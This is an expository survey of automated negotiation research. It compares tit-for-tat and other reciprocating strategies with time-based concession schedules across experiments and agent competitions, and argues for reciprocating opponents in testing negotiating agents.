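In their 1998 experiments, Faratin and colleagues compared nine groups of tactics. Three were the imitation formulas, and three were Boulware, linear and conceder schedules. The other three conceded more as the exchange of offers grew longer, regardless of the deadline. A buyer and a seller bargained over price alone, and every tactic met every other in two hundred randomly generated settings. The two price ranges always overlapped, so a deal was possible, and a party that failed to reach one scored zero.

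The researchers expected Boulware to do best when deadlines were long. It earned a lot from the deals it made, but made significantly fewer of them than the other tactics. Linear tactics came first, with the imitators close behind. With short deadlines, most tactics made far fewer deals and conceders overtook Boulware, but a linear schedule still did best. The imitators ranked about fourth with long deadlines and about third with short ones, while most other tactics' rankings changed sharply. Faratin and colleagues therefore recommended a linear tactic first and an imitative one second.

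They also observed that imitators could at best equal the top tactic. One likely reason is that an imitator copies its opponent's faults. It stalls when a Boulware opponent stalls, and it matches concessions that a firmer negotiator would have accepted without giving anything back.

These averages probably overstate how well imitation works, because six of the nine tactics conceded without waiting for the other side, so an imitator usually had concessions to copy. Faratin and colleagues left the analysis of individual pairings to later work, so their results don't show what happened when two imitators met.

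### Two issues, and the cost of failed negotiations

Lee and Chang reported results separately for each pairing of the three imitation rules and three schedules, which makes 36 pairings if it matters who opens. Each pairing ran the same 26,244 negotiations over two issues, covering every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 and several shapes of value function. The parties wanted opposite things on each issue but could differ in how much they cared about it. They had 200 rounds to agree, and the imitators responded to the utility of whole packages.

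The table shows the average utility for the party that opened. Lee and Chang averaged only over negotiations that ended in a deal. The third column counts failed negotiations as zero by multiplying each pairing's average by the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Tactic | Average utility, deals only | Average utility, failures as zero | Average rounds to a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 0.703 | 0.703 | 151 |
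| Absolute tit-for-tat | 0.679 | 0.601 | 68 |
| Linear | 0.599 | 0.599 | 82 |
| Relative tit-for-tat | 0.589 | 0.535 | 54 |
| Conceder | 0.524 | 0.524 | 58 |
| Averaged tit-for-tat | 0.477 | 0.465 | 42 |

Absolute tit-for-tat loses almost all of its lead over a plain linear schedule when failed negotiations are counted. Nearly all of these failures happened when two imitators met. Schedules concede almost everything by the deadline, so pairings that included one reached a deal virtually every time.

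Lee and Chang suggest that both parties use the same tactic, because such pairs reached high and nearly equal utilities. Two negotiators using absolute tit-for-tat did best when they reached a deal, at 0.633 and 0.631, but they did so only 58.4% of the time. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, each could expect about 0.37. Two Boulware, two linear or two conceder negotiators always reached a deal, and each side earned 0.61 or 0.62. Lee and Chang's advice therefore works for these tactics, which concede on a schedule, but not for absolute tit-for-tat.

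The imitation rules that concede too much did better against copies of themselves. Two relative imitators settled 76.6% of the time, for an expected score of 0.46 each, and two averaged imitators settled 99.9% of the time, for 0.56 each. The averaged rule scores the worst of the three against most opponents, but the best when each rule plays against itself.

Lee and Chang suspect that many failures began when one side made a sincere concession that was worth little to the other, and the other retaliated. The random term in their absolute rule probably made this worse, because it tended to make each imitator return slightly less than it received.

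The same stinginess helps against a negotiator that concedes on a schedule. Such a negotiator keeps conceding even if it gets less in return, so an opponent that holds back a little each round comes out ahead. When absolute tit-for-tat opened against Boulware, it scored 0.727 to Boulware's 0.498. It finished ahead of all five other tactics, which tit-for-tat can never do in the prisoner's dilemma. Part of tit-for-tat's high score therefore reflects how easy schedules are to exploit.

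Boulware scored highest because it exploited the other schedules even more. It scored 0.887 against conceders and 0.827 against linear negotiators, while absolute tit-for-tat scored 0.718 and 0.706. Boulware's lead would shrink if there were fewer such opponents.

The best reply depends on the opponent's tactic. If failures count as zero, the best reply to Boulware is absolute tit-for-tat, which scores 0.727. The best reply to absolute tit-for-tat is a linear schedule, which scores 0.509, and the best reply to a linear schedule is Boulware, which scores 0.827. Negotiators who could choose among the six tactics would have a reason to keep switching.

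Delay also affects the ranking. If each round took 0.3% off the value of a deal, and every deal took the average number of rounds for its pairing, absolute tit-for-tat would average about 0.48 and Boulware about 0.45. Lee and Chang add that Boulware would make few deals if the limit fell from 200 rounds to 130. That would be true only if Boulware were still set for 200 rounds, because with the earlier deadline it would start its large concessions sooner.

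Lee and Chang also measured how far each deal was from the point on the Pareto frontier where both sides get the same utility. A shorter distance means a fairer deal. Across mixed opponents, absolute tit-for-tat's deals were fairer than Boulware's, with average distances of 0.232 and 0.305. But deals between two negotiators using the same schedule were fairer than deals between two using absolute tit-for-tat, with distances of 0.118 to 0.127 compared with 0.176.

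### Nice Tit for Tat in the 2011 competition

Fixed schedules are easier opponents than programs whose designers want to win. Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, analysed the second Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, in which such programs bargain with each other. Eighteen teams entered, and eight reached the final. Each pair of finalists bargained in eight scenarios, with three minutes per negotiation and no information about each other's preferences. In some scenarios, the value of a deal fell over time.

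The version of Nice Tit for Tat that competed was more forgiving than its name suggests. When the other side made a worse offer, the agent treated it as a mistake and waited for a better one. It came seventh of 18 in the qualifying round and seventh of eight in the final. The table gives average utilities from 30 repetitions of the final. The competition's ranking excluded games between copies of the same agent, which the researchers ran separately.

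| Agent | Average in the final | Its score against Nice Tit for Tat | Nice Tit for Tat's score against it | Score against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.642 | 0.576 |
| Gahboninho | 0.740 | 0.728 | 0.716 | 0.713 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.686 | 0.718 | 0.836 | 0.776 |
| AgentK2 | 0.681 | 0.793 | 0.683 | 0.710 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.680 | 0.639 | 0.662 | 0.688 |
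| BRAMAgent | 0.680 | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.615 |
| Nice Tit for Tat | 0.678 | | | 0.634 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.617 | 0.550 | 0.578 | 0.593 |

The differences between fourth and seventh place were not statistically significant, so ranking seventh makes the result look worse than it was. But the gap to the top two was real. The winner, HardHeaded, followed a preset schedule and adapted little to its opponents.

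Baarslag and colleagues, who designed Nice Tit for Tat, explain that their agent was the only one in the tournament that matched its opponent's behavior. It was tough with tough opponents but also nice to those that conceded easily, so it exploited them too little to finish at the top.

The individual scores largely fit this explanation. Nice Tit for Tat scored 0.716 against Gahboninho, more than any other finalist, and its 0.642 against HardHeaded, the winner, was the second-best result against that agent. It fell behind against agents that conceded under pressure. For example, TheNegotiator made large concessions near the deadline, and HardHeaded scored 0.783 against it while Nice Tit for Tat scored 0.662. Against IAMhaggler2011, HardHeaded scored 0.913 and Nice Tit for Tat scored 0.836.

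Matching does not explain all of Nice Tit for Tat's results, though. The agent had the lowest score of the eight finalists in two scenarios, one about buying a car and one about a trip to Amsterdam. It was designed to aim for the Nash point, where the two sides' utilities in the car scenario had a geometric mean of 0.935, but it averaged only 0.786. It may have estimated the Nash point too low. Its designers also made it concede faster when there were many possible deals or little time left, and the car scenario had 15,625 possible deals.

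### Would the finalists switch strategies?

A tournament ranking depends on which agents enter. To see how much, Baarslag and colleagues asked whether a finalist could have earned more by switching to another finalist's strategy while the others kept theirs. A line-up is stable if no agent could gain this way.

With two players, no pair of strategies was stable. The best changes always led into the same cycle:

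1. Gahboninho meets Nice Tit for Tat and earns 0.728. Its owner would do better with AgentK2, which earns 0.793.
2. Nice Tit for Tat now earns 0.683 against AgentK2. Its owner would do better with Gahboninho, which earns 0.744.
3. AgentK2 now earns 0.633 against Gahboninho. Its owner would do better with Nice Tit for Tat, which earns 0.716, and the cycle starts again.

HardHeaded, the tournament's winner, is not part of this cycle. Its average came from doing well against many different agents.

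With eight players, the one stable line-up was seven copies of Gahboninho and one of Nice Tit for Tat. When the best change was made at each step, 37% of possible starting line-ups ended there. The rest ended in a cycle of line-ups in which HardHeaded always scored highest.

Nice Tit for Tat earns 0.716 from Gahboninho in the stable line-up, only slightly more than the 0.713 a Gahboninho would earn in its place. A second Nice Tit for Tat would average 0.704, less than the 0.715 of the Gahboninho it replaced, because the two reciprocators would earn only 0.634 from each other. The analysis supports having one reciprocator among many agents of another kind, which is a much weaker result than a population of reciprocators in which no agent would gain by switching strategy.

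### Does it do better on other measures?

Baarslag and colleagues argue that, besides average utility, a negotiator's results against copies of itself and against a wide range of opponents probably matter for practical use. HardHeaded, for example, wins by waiting for others to give way, so it depends on opponents who will. In the scenario about electricity use, where the parties' interests clashed strongly, two copies of it never reached a deal.

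This argument gives Nice Tit for Tat only limited support. Its negotiations with the other finalists produced an average combined score of 1.37 for the two sides, barely more than HardHeaded's 1.36. IAMhaggler2011, which predicted its opponent's offers and chose its own pace accordingly, averaged 1.53. When each agent negotiated with a copy of itself, Nice Tit for Tat ranked only fifth. Its copies earned 0.634 each, compared with 0.776 each for copies of IAMhaggler2011. In Axelrod's tournaments, by contrast, two tit-for-tat players earned the full reward for mutual cooperation.

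Axelrod counted each strategy's games against a copy of itself in its score. Doing the same here would put Gahboninho first with 0.736 and HardHeaded second with 0.727. Nice Tit for Tat would still score about 0.67, so leaving those games out doesn't explain its middling result.

Nice Tit for Tat did better where good deals were hard to find. In a scenario about choosing groceries, most possible deals were poor for both sides, and agents had to search for the few that suited both. Nice Tit for Tat came second with a score of 0.753, ahead of HardHeaded's 0.724. When Baarslag and colleagues repeated the switching analysis for this scenario, they found a stable line-up in which every agent was IAMhaggler2011, and a separate cycle of agents that aimed to exploit their opponents. The researchers suggest that tough play can backfire here because the parties seldom reach the deals that suit both.

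The competition's rules also limited what reciprocity could achieve. Baarslag and colleagues describe Nice Tit for Tat as trying to influence its opponents by rewarding their concessions, as well as adapting to them. That works only if opponents detect the reward and respond to it within three minutes. Each negotiation began with a fresh copy of both agents, so an opponent had no record that cooperation had worked in an earlier negotiation.

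### MiCRO and later competitions

MiCRO, the agent that offers a new deal only if the other side has offered at least as many as it has, has a better record. According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, it came ninth of 19 in the 2022 competition and second of 15 in 2023. A later analysis of the 2022 entries found that MiCRO formed the best equilibrium of any agent submitted. In other experiments, it consistently outperformed top agents from earlier competitions.

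One plausible reason is that MiCRO reciprocates the number of concessions and ignores their size. In the running example, suppose the supplier opens with €2,000 and three weeks, and the buyer asks for €1,000 and one week. The supplier then offers €2,000 and one week, which raises the buyer's utility from 0 to 0.70. A buyer using Nice Tit for Tat would accept, because the supplier has reached the Nash point. A buyer using MiCRO would move one place down its list and ask for €1,500 and one week, worth 0.85 to the buyer. If the supplier repeated its offer, the MiCRO buyer would accept on the next turn.

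With only nine possible deals, this gains the buyer one extra chance at a better price. With thousands of deals, each step down the list is tiny, so an opponent that makes large concessions gets very little back. MiCRO therefore avoids the generosity that hurt Nice Tit for Tat's results. But it has no rule for the last seconds, so if a hardliner keeps repeating one offer, MiCRO soon stops conceding and the negotiation fails. Nice Tit for Tat would accept the offer just before the deadline.

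MiCRO's designers did not intend it for practical use. They argued that the competition's traditional scenarios might be too simple to show the value of sophisticated opponent models, so a high rank for MiCRO may reflect the simplicity of the scenarios as much as the merits of reciprocity.

With three or more parties, a reciprocator must also decide whose concessions to match. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* considers matching the party that has made the most new offers, the average party or the one that has made the fewest. If two agents match the most active party, they can keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third concedes nothing, and may end up with a deal that is excellent for the third party and poor for themselves. The multilateral version of MiCRO therefore matches the least active party.

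This creates a different problem, because accepting an offer doesn't count as making one. Suppose agent B has made one offer fewer than A and C, who are waiting for B to catch up. A repeats an old offer, and B accepts it because it is better than the new offer B was about to make. C rejects it and repeats an old offer of its own. Nobody's count has changed, so the same thing can happen again until time runs out. Counting the acceptance of a new offer as a concession solves this. With this change, MiCRO outperformed the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions, which all involved three-party negotiations.

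### People against a reciprocating program

Programs in these competitions may exchange thousands of offers, but people exchange far fewer. *Deniz* (Jonker and Aydoğan, 2021) cites negotiation experts who put the usual number of rounds between about three in the United States and 20 in North Africa. The paper presents an agent, also called Deniz, designed for negotiations of this length. The agent plans its concessions around the number of rounds it expects and adds a form of tit-for-tat so that opponents cannot just wait for it to give in.

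Deniz retaliates slowly. If an opponent that has been cooperating makes a series of selfish steps, each better for itself and worse for Deniz, Deniz repeats its offer after the first step, concedes after the second and responds in kind only after the third. If a step hurts both sides, Deniz compares its planned concession with an offer on the estimated Pareto frontier that is worth about as much to the opponent as the opponent's last offer, and proposes whichever is better for Deniz. In most other cases it concedes.

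Jonker and Aydoğan had 78 students in Turkey and the Netherlands negotiate a job contract with Deniz. The contract covered six issues, including salary, working hours and days at home, with 540 possible combinations. Some students had a program that displayed the possible deals and could suggest offers.

| | Students' average utility | Deniz's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 0.50 | 0.69 |
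| With help | 0.53 | 0.68 |

Deniz's advantage was statistically significant in both conditions. The suggestions came from Deniz's own strategy, but the students asked for only 2.3 on average, and 29 of them never asked. When an experimenter followed every suggestion, the experimenter scored 0.58 and Deniz 0.68. Better offers would therefore have raised the students' scores without lowering Deniz's much, but judging by that one negotiation, Deniz would still have scored higher.

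These results don't show how much of the advantage came from reciprocity. Deniz could also search all the possible deals for ones that suited both sides, which is hard to do by hand with six issues. The experiment did not include a version with the same schedule and preference model but no tit-for-tat, which would have separated the two effects.

The experimenters also tried to exploit Deniz themselves. They knew how it worked and could see a map of the possible deals. Each approach produced one negotiation:

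| Experimenter's approach | Experimenter's utility | Deniz's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Concede every time | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Stay close to a fair deal and wait | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Explore, with some concessions and some retreats | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Jonker and Aydoğan conclude that Deniz is robust against exploitation. The first result partly supports this, since Deniz conceded much more slowly than an opponent that always gave in. The third result is less reassuring, because the experimenter who mixed concessions with retreats earned more than the 0.70 that the Nash point offered that side, while Deniz earned less than its own 0.58. Deniz's slow retaliation may have helped the experimenter, since an opponent who retreats once or twice and then cooperates never faces a retreat in return. However, this was a single negotiation by an expert, so it shows only that such an outcome is possible.

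Afterwards, the students rated Deniz as competitive and not very human. Axelrod thought tit-for-tat succeeded partly because other players could easily see what it was doing. That is harder to see with six issues and private preferences, where a concession from Deniz might look like another demand.

The computer science and engineering students were also keener to negotiate with Deniz again, averaging 4.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.4 for the business students. The business students had learned not to give in easily, and they repeated their offers more often. Jonker and Aydoğan report that Deniz then repeated its own offers, which would have made it seem tougher.

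Deniz's published rule for the main part of a negotiation prescribes a different response, which is to count a repeated offer as cooperative and answer it with a concession. But after the expected number of rounds, ten in this experiment, Deniz only repeats its offers. Students who held out that long would have met a stubborn opponent even if Deniz was reacting to the round count and no longer to them.

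## Why an opponent that reacts tests more than a clock

Researchers also use reciprocal strategies to test other negotiators. A negotiator can do well against a time-based opponent just by waiting, but a reciprocator concedes only in return for concessions. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* accepts that time-based opponents provide clear benchmarks, but argues that only behaviour-based ones can show traits such as fairness.

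### Against a clock, the question is when to stop

Suppose a player and a time-based opponent are dividing a fixed sum. The opponent opens by asking for everything, has a reservation value of 0 and follows the usual schedule with k = 0. By round t it offers the player a share of (t/T)^(1/β), where T is the deadline. If a deal keeps a fraction d of its value through each round of delay, accepting in round t is worth

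U(t) = (t/T)^(1/β) · d^t

Waiting raises the first factor and lowers the second. To find the best moment, take the logarithm of U and set its rate of change to zero:

1/(βt) + ln d = 0, so t = −1/(β ln d)

The term 1/(βt) is the offer's proportional growth rate, and −ln d is the rate at which delay reduces its value. The growth rate falls as t rises, so the player should wait until the two rates are equal and then accept. If the formula gives a time after the deadline, the player should accept in the last round in which a deal still counts.

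The deadline itself drops out of the formula, as *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out in its own derivation. A reservation value above 0 makes no difference either, because it shrinks all the opponent's offers by the same proportion. With d = 0.9 and 20 rounds, the results are:

| Opponent | Formula gives | Best round | Share offered | Value after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
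| Boulware, β = 0.2 | 47.5 | 20 (deadline) | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Linear, β = 1 | 9.5 | 9 or 10 | 0.45 or 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Conceder, β = 5 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Without discounting, an agent loses nothing by waiting, and holding out until the deadline is best for every β. *AAPPeC* (2015), a design for software agents that bargain with online services on behalf of consumers, cites a 2008 proof that "sit-and-wait" is then the dominant strategy, whatever the partner does. But the design assumes that both sides base their concessions on time, and waiting works poorly against a partner who imitates.

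The player's own offers still matter in one respect, because a time-based opponent accepts any offer that meets its current demand. Suppose the supplier in the running example follows a linear schedule and now wants a deal worth 0.70 to it. It might ask for about €1,570 and three weeks, which is worth only 0.13 to the buyer. If the buyer proposes €2,000 and one week, the deal is worth 0.70 to each of them. A time-based opponent can therefore test whether a negotiator finds good trades, but not whether the negotiator can get it to lower its demand, because that demand depends only on time.

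### The same player against both opponents

In a 20-round negotiation without discounting, one player always asks for everything. Its opponent, a linear conceder, lowers its own demand by 0.05 every round, so by round 19 it offers the player 0.95. The player accepts, having given up only 0.05.

If an absolute tit-for-tat player replaces the conceder, also opens by asking for everything and makes no unprompted concession, it has no concession to copy. It therefore repeats its opening demand for 20 rounds, and both sides get 0.

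A second player, who lowers its demand by 0.05 a round, gets about half from either opponent:

| Player | Against linear conceder | Against absolute tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Never concedes | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Concedes 0.05 a round | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The players rank in opposite orders against the two opponents. A designer who tests only against conceders would choose the player who never concedes, and would find out how it handles a reciprocator only after deploying it.

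To produce this reversal, an opponent must both react to offers and refuse a bad deal at the end. Because of its late acceptance rule, Nice Tit for Tat would give a player who never concedes as good a result as a Boulware schedule would.

### What a negotiator has to do against a reciprocator

A player facing a reciprocator has to draw out concessions, and some offers do this while giving up less utility than others. If the buyer raises its offer from €1,000 to €1,500 for delivery in one week, it loses 0.15 in utility and the supplier gains 0.35. A supplier that reciprocates by giving back up to that 0.35 can cut delivery from three weeks to one, which lowers its own utility by only 0.30 and raises the buyer's by 0.70. A supplier that concedes on a fixed schedule would lower its demand by the same amount whether the buyer had moved on price, on delivery or not at all.

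The player may also have to repair a stand-off. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* describes one involving an agent that simulates about 50,000 possible continuations before each offer. In a negotiation with ten issues and no known deadline, the agent outscored plain tit-for-tat, reaching deals after an average of 34 proposals, but its negotiations with Nice Tit for Tat never ended. The agent would not concede enough to satisfy Nice Tit for Tat, which had overestimated the Nash point and could not use its late acceptance rule without a known deadline. The paper calls the result a draw, though neither side got a deal. An opponent that concedes on a schedule would have ended the stand-off and hidden the problem.

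A clock also can't test how well a player signals. A player can step backward to show that the partner's last offer was unwelcome, or concede early on price to show that delivery matters more. Plain tit-for-tat tests this skill only crudely, because it responds to the size of a step without inferring what the player wants. Nice Tit for Tat also learns from which issue the player concedes on, so the player can help it find a better offer.

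Finally, the player needs some restraint. Suppose an absolute imitator has come down to a demand of 0.60 and the player raises its own demand by 0.10. The imitator goes back up to 0.70. A linear conceder would have continued down to 0.55, so a player that raises its demand against a clock loses only time.

### An experiment that separates them

Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders*, measured how much the choice of opponent can change a comparison of methods that a team uses to agree on each offer. They simulated three friends with different priorities who bargain as a team with a hotel in Rome over price, cancellation fee, payment deadline and a bar discount. Earlier tests of these methods had used only time-based opponents.

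Under one method, a mediator built each offer issue by issue until it satisfied every member. Under another, the members proposed offers and voted for those they found acceptable. Under the third, they ranked the proposals. Each member's demands followed a Boulware schedule, with β either below 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.99. The opponents included Agent Smith, a program that concedes steadily, and Nice Tit for Tat. The table gives the members' average utility over ten negotiations:

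| Team's method | Members' β | Against Agent Smith | Against Nice Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Unanimity | Below 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Simple voting | Below 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Ranked voting | Below 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Against Agent Smith, the results of the three methods with late concessions were statistically indistinguishable. Agent Smith had conceded everything before the team started conceding, so it hardly mattered how the members chose their offers. Against Nice Tit for Tat, the three methods' results differed by up to 0.28. Conceding later gained the unanimous team 0.29 against Agent Smith but nothing against Nice Tit for Tat.

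Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues credit the unanimous team's success to the guarantee that every offer satisfied all its members. Another possible reason is that the team's offers were better for the hotel and so earned more in return. The mediator estimated which issues mattered most to the hotel and tried to leave those for last, so that it could concede any the members did not need. Either way, the difference did not show in the tests against Agent Smith.

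The experiment covers one scenario and one reciprocator, so it cannot show that reciprocators always separate strategies better. It also included three competitive programs, and against each of them the three late-conceding methods differed by no more than 0.08.

### The case for fixed opponents

An opponent that reacts makes results harder to interpret. If a negotiator does badly against tit-for-tat, its offers may be at fault, or the opponent may have misread a reasonable concession and started a run of retaliation. Small differences can also grow as each side responds to the other. With a fixed opponent, the tester knows that any difference between two negotiators' results comes from the negotiators.

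In *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011) tested agents against two opponents, a linear conceder and a hardliner. They wanted opponents that were simple, so that the results would depend on the agent being tested, and deterministic, to reduce random variation. They also wanted opponents that would not end the negotiation early, so that the agent had time to show how it bids.

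To measure how an agent responded, they defined its concession rate. The final deal would not do, because a breakdown gives both sides 0 however much each has conceded. They used the agent's lowest demand instead, meaning the least utility for itself that it asked for at any point. The scale ends at the agent's "full yield utility", which is what the other side's best deal is worth to the agent. An agent has no reason to go lower, because the other side would always accept its own best deal. With L for the lowest demand and F for the full yield utility,

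concession rate = (1 − max(L, F)) / (1 − F)

If an agent's lowest demand is 0.8 and the other side's best deal is worth F = 0.2 to it, its concession rate is (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.25. Dividing by 1 − F makes different scenarios comparable. If the agent's utility can only vary between 0.9 and 1, a lowest demand of 0.95 gives a concession rate of 0.5.

Baarslag and colleagues tested 13 agents in two scenarios, a sale of bicycle parts and talks between England and Zimbabwe on tobacco control. They sorted the agents into four orientations. A matcher concedes to the conceder but not to the hardliner, and an inverter does the opposite. A conceder gives way to both opponents, and a competitor to neither. These are some of the results:

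| Agent | Rate against linear conceder | Rate against hardliner | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Nice Tit for Tat | 0.42 | 0.01 | Matcher |
| Boulware (β = 0.2) | 0.14 | 1.00 | Inverter |
| Yushu | 0.11 | 0.95 | Inverter |
| Linear conceder | 0.43 | 1.00 | Conceder |
| Random Walker | 0.97 | 1.00 | Conceder |
| Agent K | 0.12 | 0.18 | Competitor |
| Hardliner | 0.00 | 0.00 | Competitor |

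Simple Nice Tit for Tat is a version of the relative rule, not the program that competed in 2011. Against the linear conceder, it conceded almost exactly as much as another linear conceder did, but against the hardliner the two conceded very different amounts. So a pair of fixed opponents can reveal that an agent reciprocates, even though neither opponent does. The method also placed similar strategies close together. It put Yushu, which makes most of its concessions late, next to Boulware.

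The orientations describe results, though, and a result can have more than one cause. A Boulware agent follows the same schedule against everyone, even though the label "inverter" suggests that it is tough on soft opponents and soft on tough ones. It conceded little to the linear conceder because the two reached a deal before the steep part of its schedule. If they were dividing a fixed sum, they would meet about three-quarters of the way to the deadline, when the Boulware agent had given up only a quarter of the sum. It conceded more to the hardliner, which let the schedule run to its end. Random Walker likewise ranks as the most generous agent in the table because some of its random offers happen to be very poor for itself.

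The measure also ignores what an agent accepts. An agent that demands 1.0 throughout and then accepts 0.2 in the last second has a concession rate of 0. Baarslag and colleagues acknowledge that they studied bidding, not acceptance, and that their scenarios had no discounting. Because only the lowest demand counts, an agent that makes one large concession by mistake and withdraws it gets the same score as one that concedes steadily to the same level. Hindriks and colleagues designed their six classes of step to capture the pattern of offers that a single figure leaves out.

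Despite these gaps, fixed opponents are useful for testing how an agent responds to toughness and to generosity, which is what they were chosen for. They can't test whether the agent can change another party's behavior, because neither the conceder nor the hardliner reacts to what the agent does.

### Telling a clock from a reciprocator

A negotiator that doesn't know which kind of opponent it faces has to work this out from the offers. For a time-based opponent, a simple calculation gives β. Let C(t) be the total amount the opponent has conceded t rounds after its opening offer. The schedule makes C(t) proportional to t^(1/β), so for any two rounds s and t,

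β = ln(t/s) / ln(C(t)/C(s))

If the total doubles between rounds 5 and 10, β is 1, and if it quadruples, β is 0.5. In *An Efficient Technique for Detecting Time-dependent Tactics in Agent Negotiations*, Brzostowski and Kowalczyk apply this idea to many pairs of offers. A time-based opponent should give the same β for every pair, so they treat a small spread in the estimates as evidence that the opponent follows a schedule. The calculation doesn't require the deadline or the reservation value. Together with the stopping formula, it can be used to plan the rest of the negotiation after three offers from a perfectly regular opponent.

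In 25 simulated negotiations, the method recovered values of β from 0.1 to 10 almost exactly, though the spread was wider at 10, where the opponent's offers barely change after the first few rounds. Nonlinear regression, which fits a whole curve to the offers, did as well except when β was 0.1, where its estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.39. Regression can also predict the opponent's deadline and reservation value, which *Modelling Agents Behaviour in Automated Negotiation* uses to let an agent abandon a pointless negotiation early.

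Both parties in all 25 negotiations followed schedules, so the test does not show whether the method would mistake an imitator for a player following a schedule, though it easily could. In the earlier price example, the seller using the absolute rule copied a steady buyer and came down by $10 a round. Those offers give a β of exactly 1 with no spread, as a linear schedule would, so a player who concedes steadily cannot tell an imitator from an opponent following a linear schedule.

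The remedy is to do something irregular and watch the reply. *How to Recognize and Explain Bidding Strategies in Negotiation Support Systems* (Koeman, Hindriks and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure for people, who may exchange only a few offers, to distinguish four types of opponent: hardheaded, conceder, tit-for-tat and random.

1. The player opens with its best deal.
2. The player concedes moderately, by about 0.1. A smaller step in return suggests a hardheaded opponent, and a step at least as large suggests a conceder or tit-for-tat.
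3. If the opponent seems hardheaded, the player makes a large concession to see whether the reply is still small. Otherwise, the player takes a moderate step back. Tit-for-tat steps back too, while a conceder does not.
4. If the type is still uncertain, the player repeats its offer. Tit-for-tat then repeats its own, and a conceder repeats or concedes. Any other reply points to a random opponent.

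Koeman and colleagues state that this procedure identifies the opponent in three or four rounds, unless a random opponent happens to behave like one of the others. It relies on a tit-for-tat player mirroring every step. The more forgiving Nice Tit for Tat of 2011 would not step back, so the procedure would wrongly rule out tit-for-tat.

A player who is waiting for a time-based opponent to concede loses nothing by probing it. Tit-for-tat responds to each probe, so after the player concedes, retreats and pauses, both sides are back near their opening demands. With d at 0.9, four rounds of this reduce the deal's value by about a third.

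More complicated strategies take much longer to recognize. In *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies*, Li, Murukannaiah and Jonker (2021) trained a neural network to tell ten strategies apart: random offers, Boulware and eight finalists from the annual negotiating competition. The network received the utilities of successive offers and the class of each step under the six-class scheme. Li and colleagues generated the data by having each strategy negotiate with Nice Tit for Tat, because they wanted a player that would not end the negotiation early by conceding too easily or make the opponent leave by being too tough.

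When the network knew the range of preferences the opponent might have, its average accuracy over four scenarios was 39% after 20 rounds, 62% after 60 and 67% after 80. Guessing would give 10%. Accuracy jumped to 92% after all 100 rounds, when it was too late to use the information in the same negotiation. Li and colleagues suspect that most of the finalists stay tough until the end, so their last few offers reveal the most.

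Accuracy was lower in small scenarios. With only 18 possible deals, an agent that concedes as often as it can still has to repeat itself in 83 of 100 offers, so it looks much like a stubborn one. When the network was trained on one scenario and tested on another, its accuracy after 60 rounds was between 22% and 58%. Li and colleagues expect that opponents will also learn to conceal their strategies, and leave how to detect that to future work.

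### Where tit-for-tat falls short as a test

Once a player has recognized a simple imitator, it can calculate the imitator's replies in advance, which removes much of the difficulty. If a player and an absolute tit-for-tat player both open by demanding the whole of a fixed sum, the player knows that the imitator will match its total concession, so they will meet near the middle whether it concedes quickly or slowly. Because discounting makes later agreements worth less, it should concede at once. If it drops its demand from 1.0 to 0.51 in round 2, the imitator offers it 0.49 in round 3, which is worth 0.36 with a discount factor d of 0.9. If it instead concedes 0.05 a round, they reach an even split in round 12, and its half is worth only 0.14.

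A program could learn this one move by trial and error and score well without being able to draw a concession from any other opponent. MiCRO ignores the size of a concession, so it would concede almost nothing in response to the jump, and a hardliner would concede nothing.

A program trained against one of the imitation formulas may also learn that an exaggerated opening offer raises its score, and never learn to cooperate. A tester therefore can't interpret a high score against tit-for-tat without also checking how the program got it and what the opponent received.

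Testing against several reciprocators would help if they differ in ways that matter. They could measure concessions by their own utility or by both parties', return them in full or in part, and retaliate at once or after a delay. They should also behave differently near the deadline, since an opponent that accepts anything at the end rewards stubbornness. If the tester varies these settings at random and keeps some opponents out of training, a program cannot succeed by memorizing how one opponent replies.

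### How researchers choose their opponents

The choice of opponents often depends on what is available. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* was designed for negotiations without a known deadline, which ruled out every time-based opponent and left random offers, tit-for-tat and Nice Tit for Tat. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues took their opponents from three of the four orientations, leaving out inverters because of technical problems. In 2020, *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* noted that bargaining had no equivalent of the Axelrod library, a software collection of hundreds of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It used two forms of tit-for-tat alongside time-based opponents.

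Past competition entries are a source of more varied opponents, and the simulation platform GENIUS includes many of them. They are harder to beat than textbook schedules, but few reciprocate. Baarslag and colleagues classified the seven entries from the 2010 competition and found no matchers. Because tit-for-tat does poorly in such contests, a pool of past winners tends to leave out the opponents that would test for cooperation.

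An average score across all opponents can hide how a team did against each one. In the hotel experiment, the team that used simple voting and conceded late averaged 0.71 across Agent Smith and Nice Tit for Tat, while the team that required unanimity and conceded earlier averaged 0.70. The first team took almost everything from Agent Smith, which concedes, but did badly against Nice Tit for Tat, which reciprocates. The second did about equally well against both.

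## What learning negotiators do against tit-for-tat

Programs that learn to negotiate are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high rewards. It ends up with whatever behavior earned the highest rewards against its training opponents. If those opponents all concede according to the time elapsed, whatever the program offers, training gives it no reason to learn how to earn a concession.

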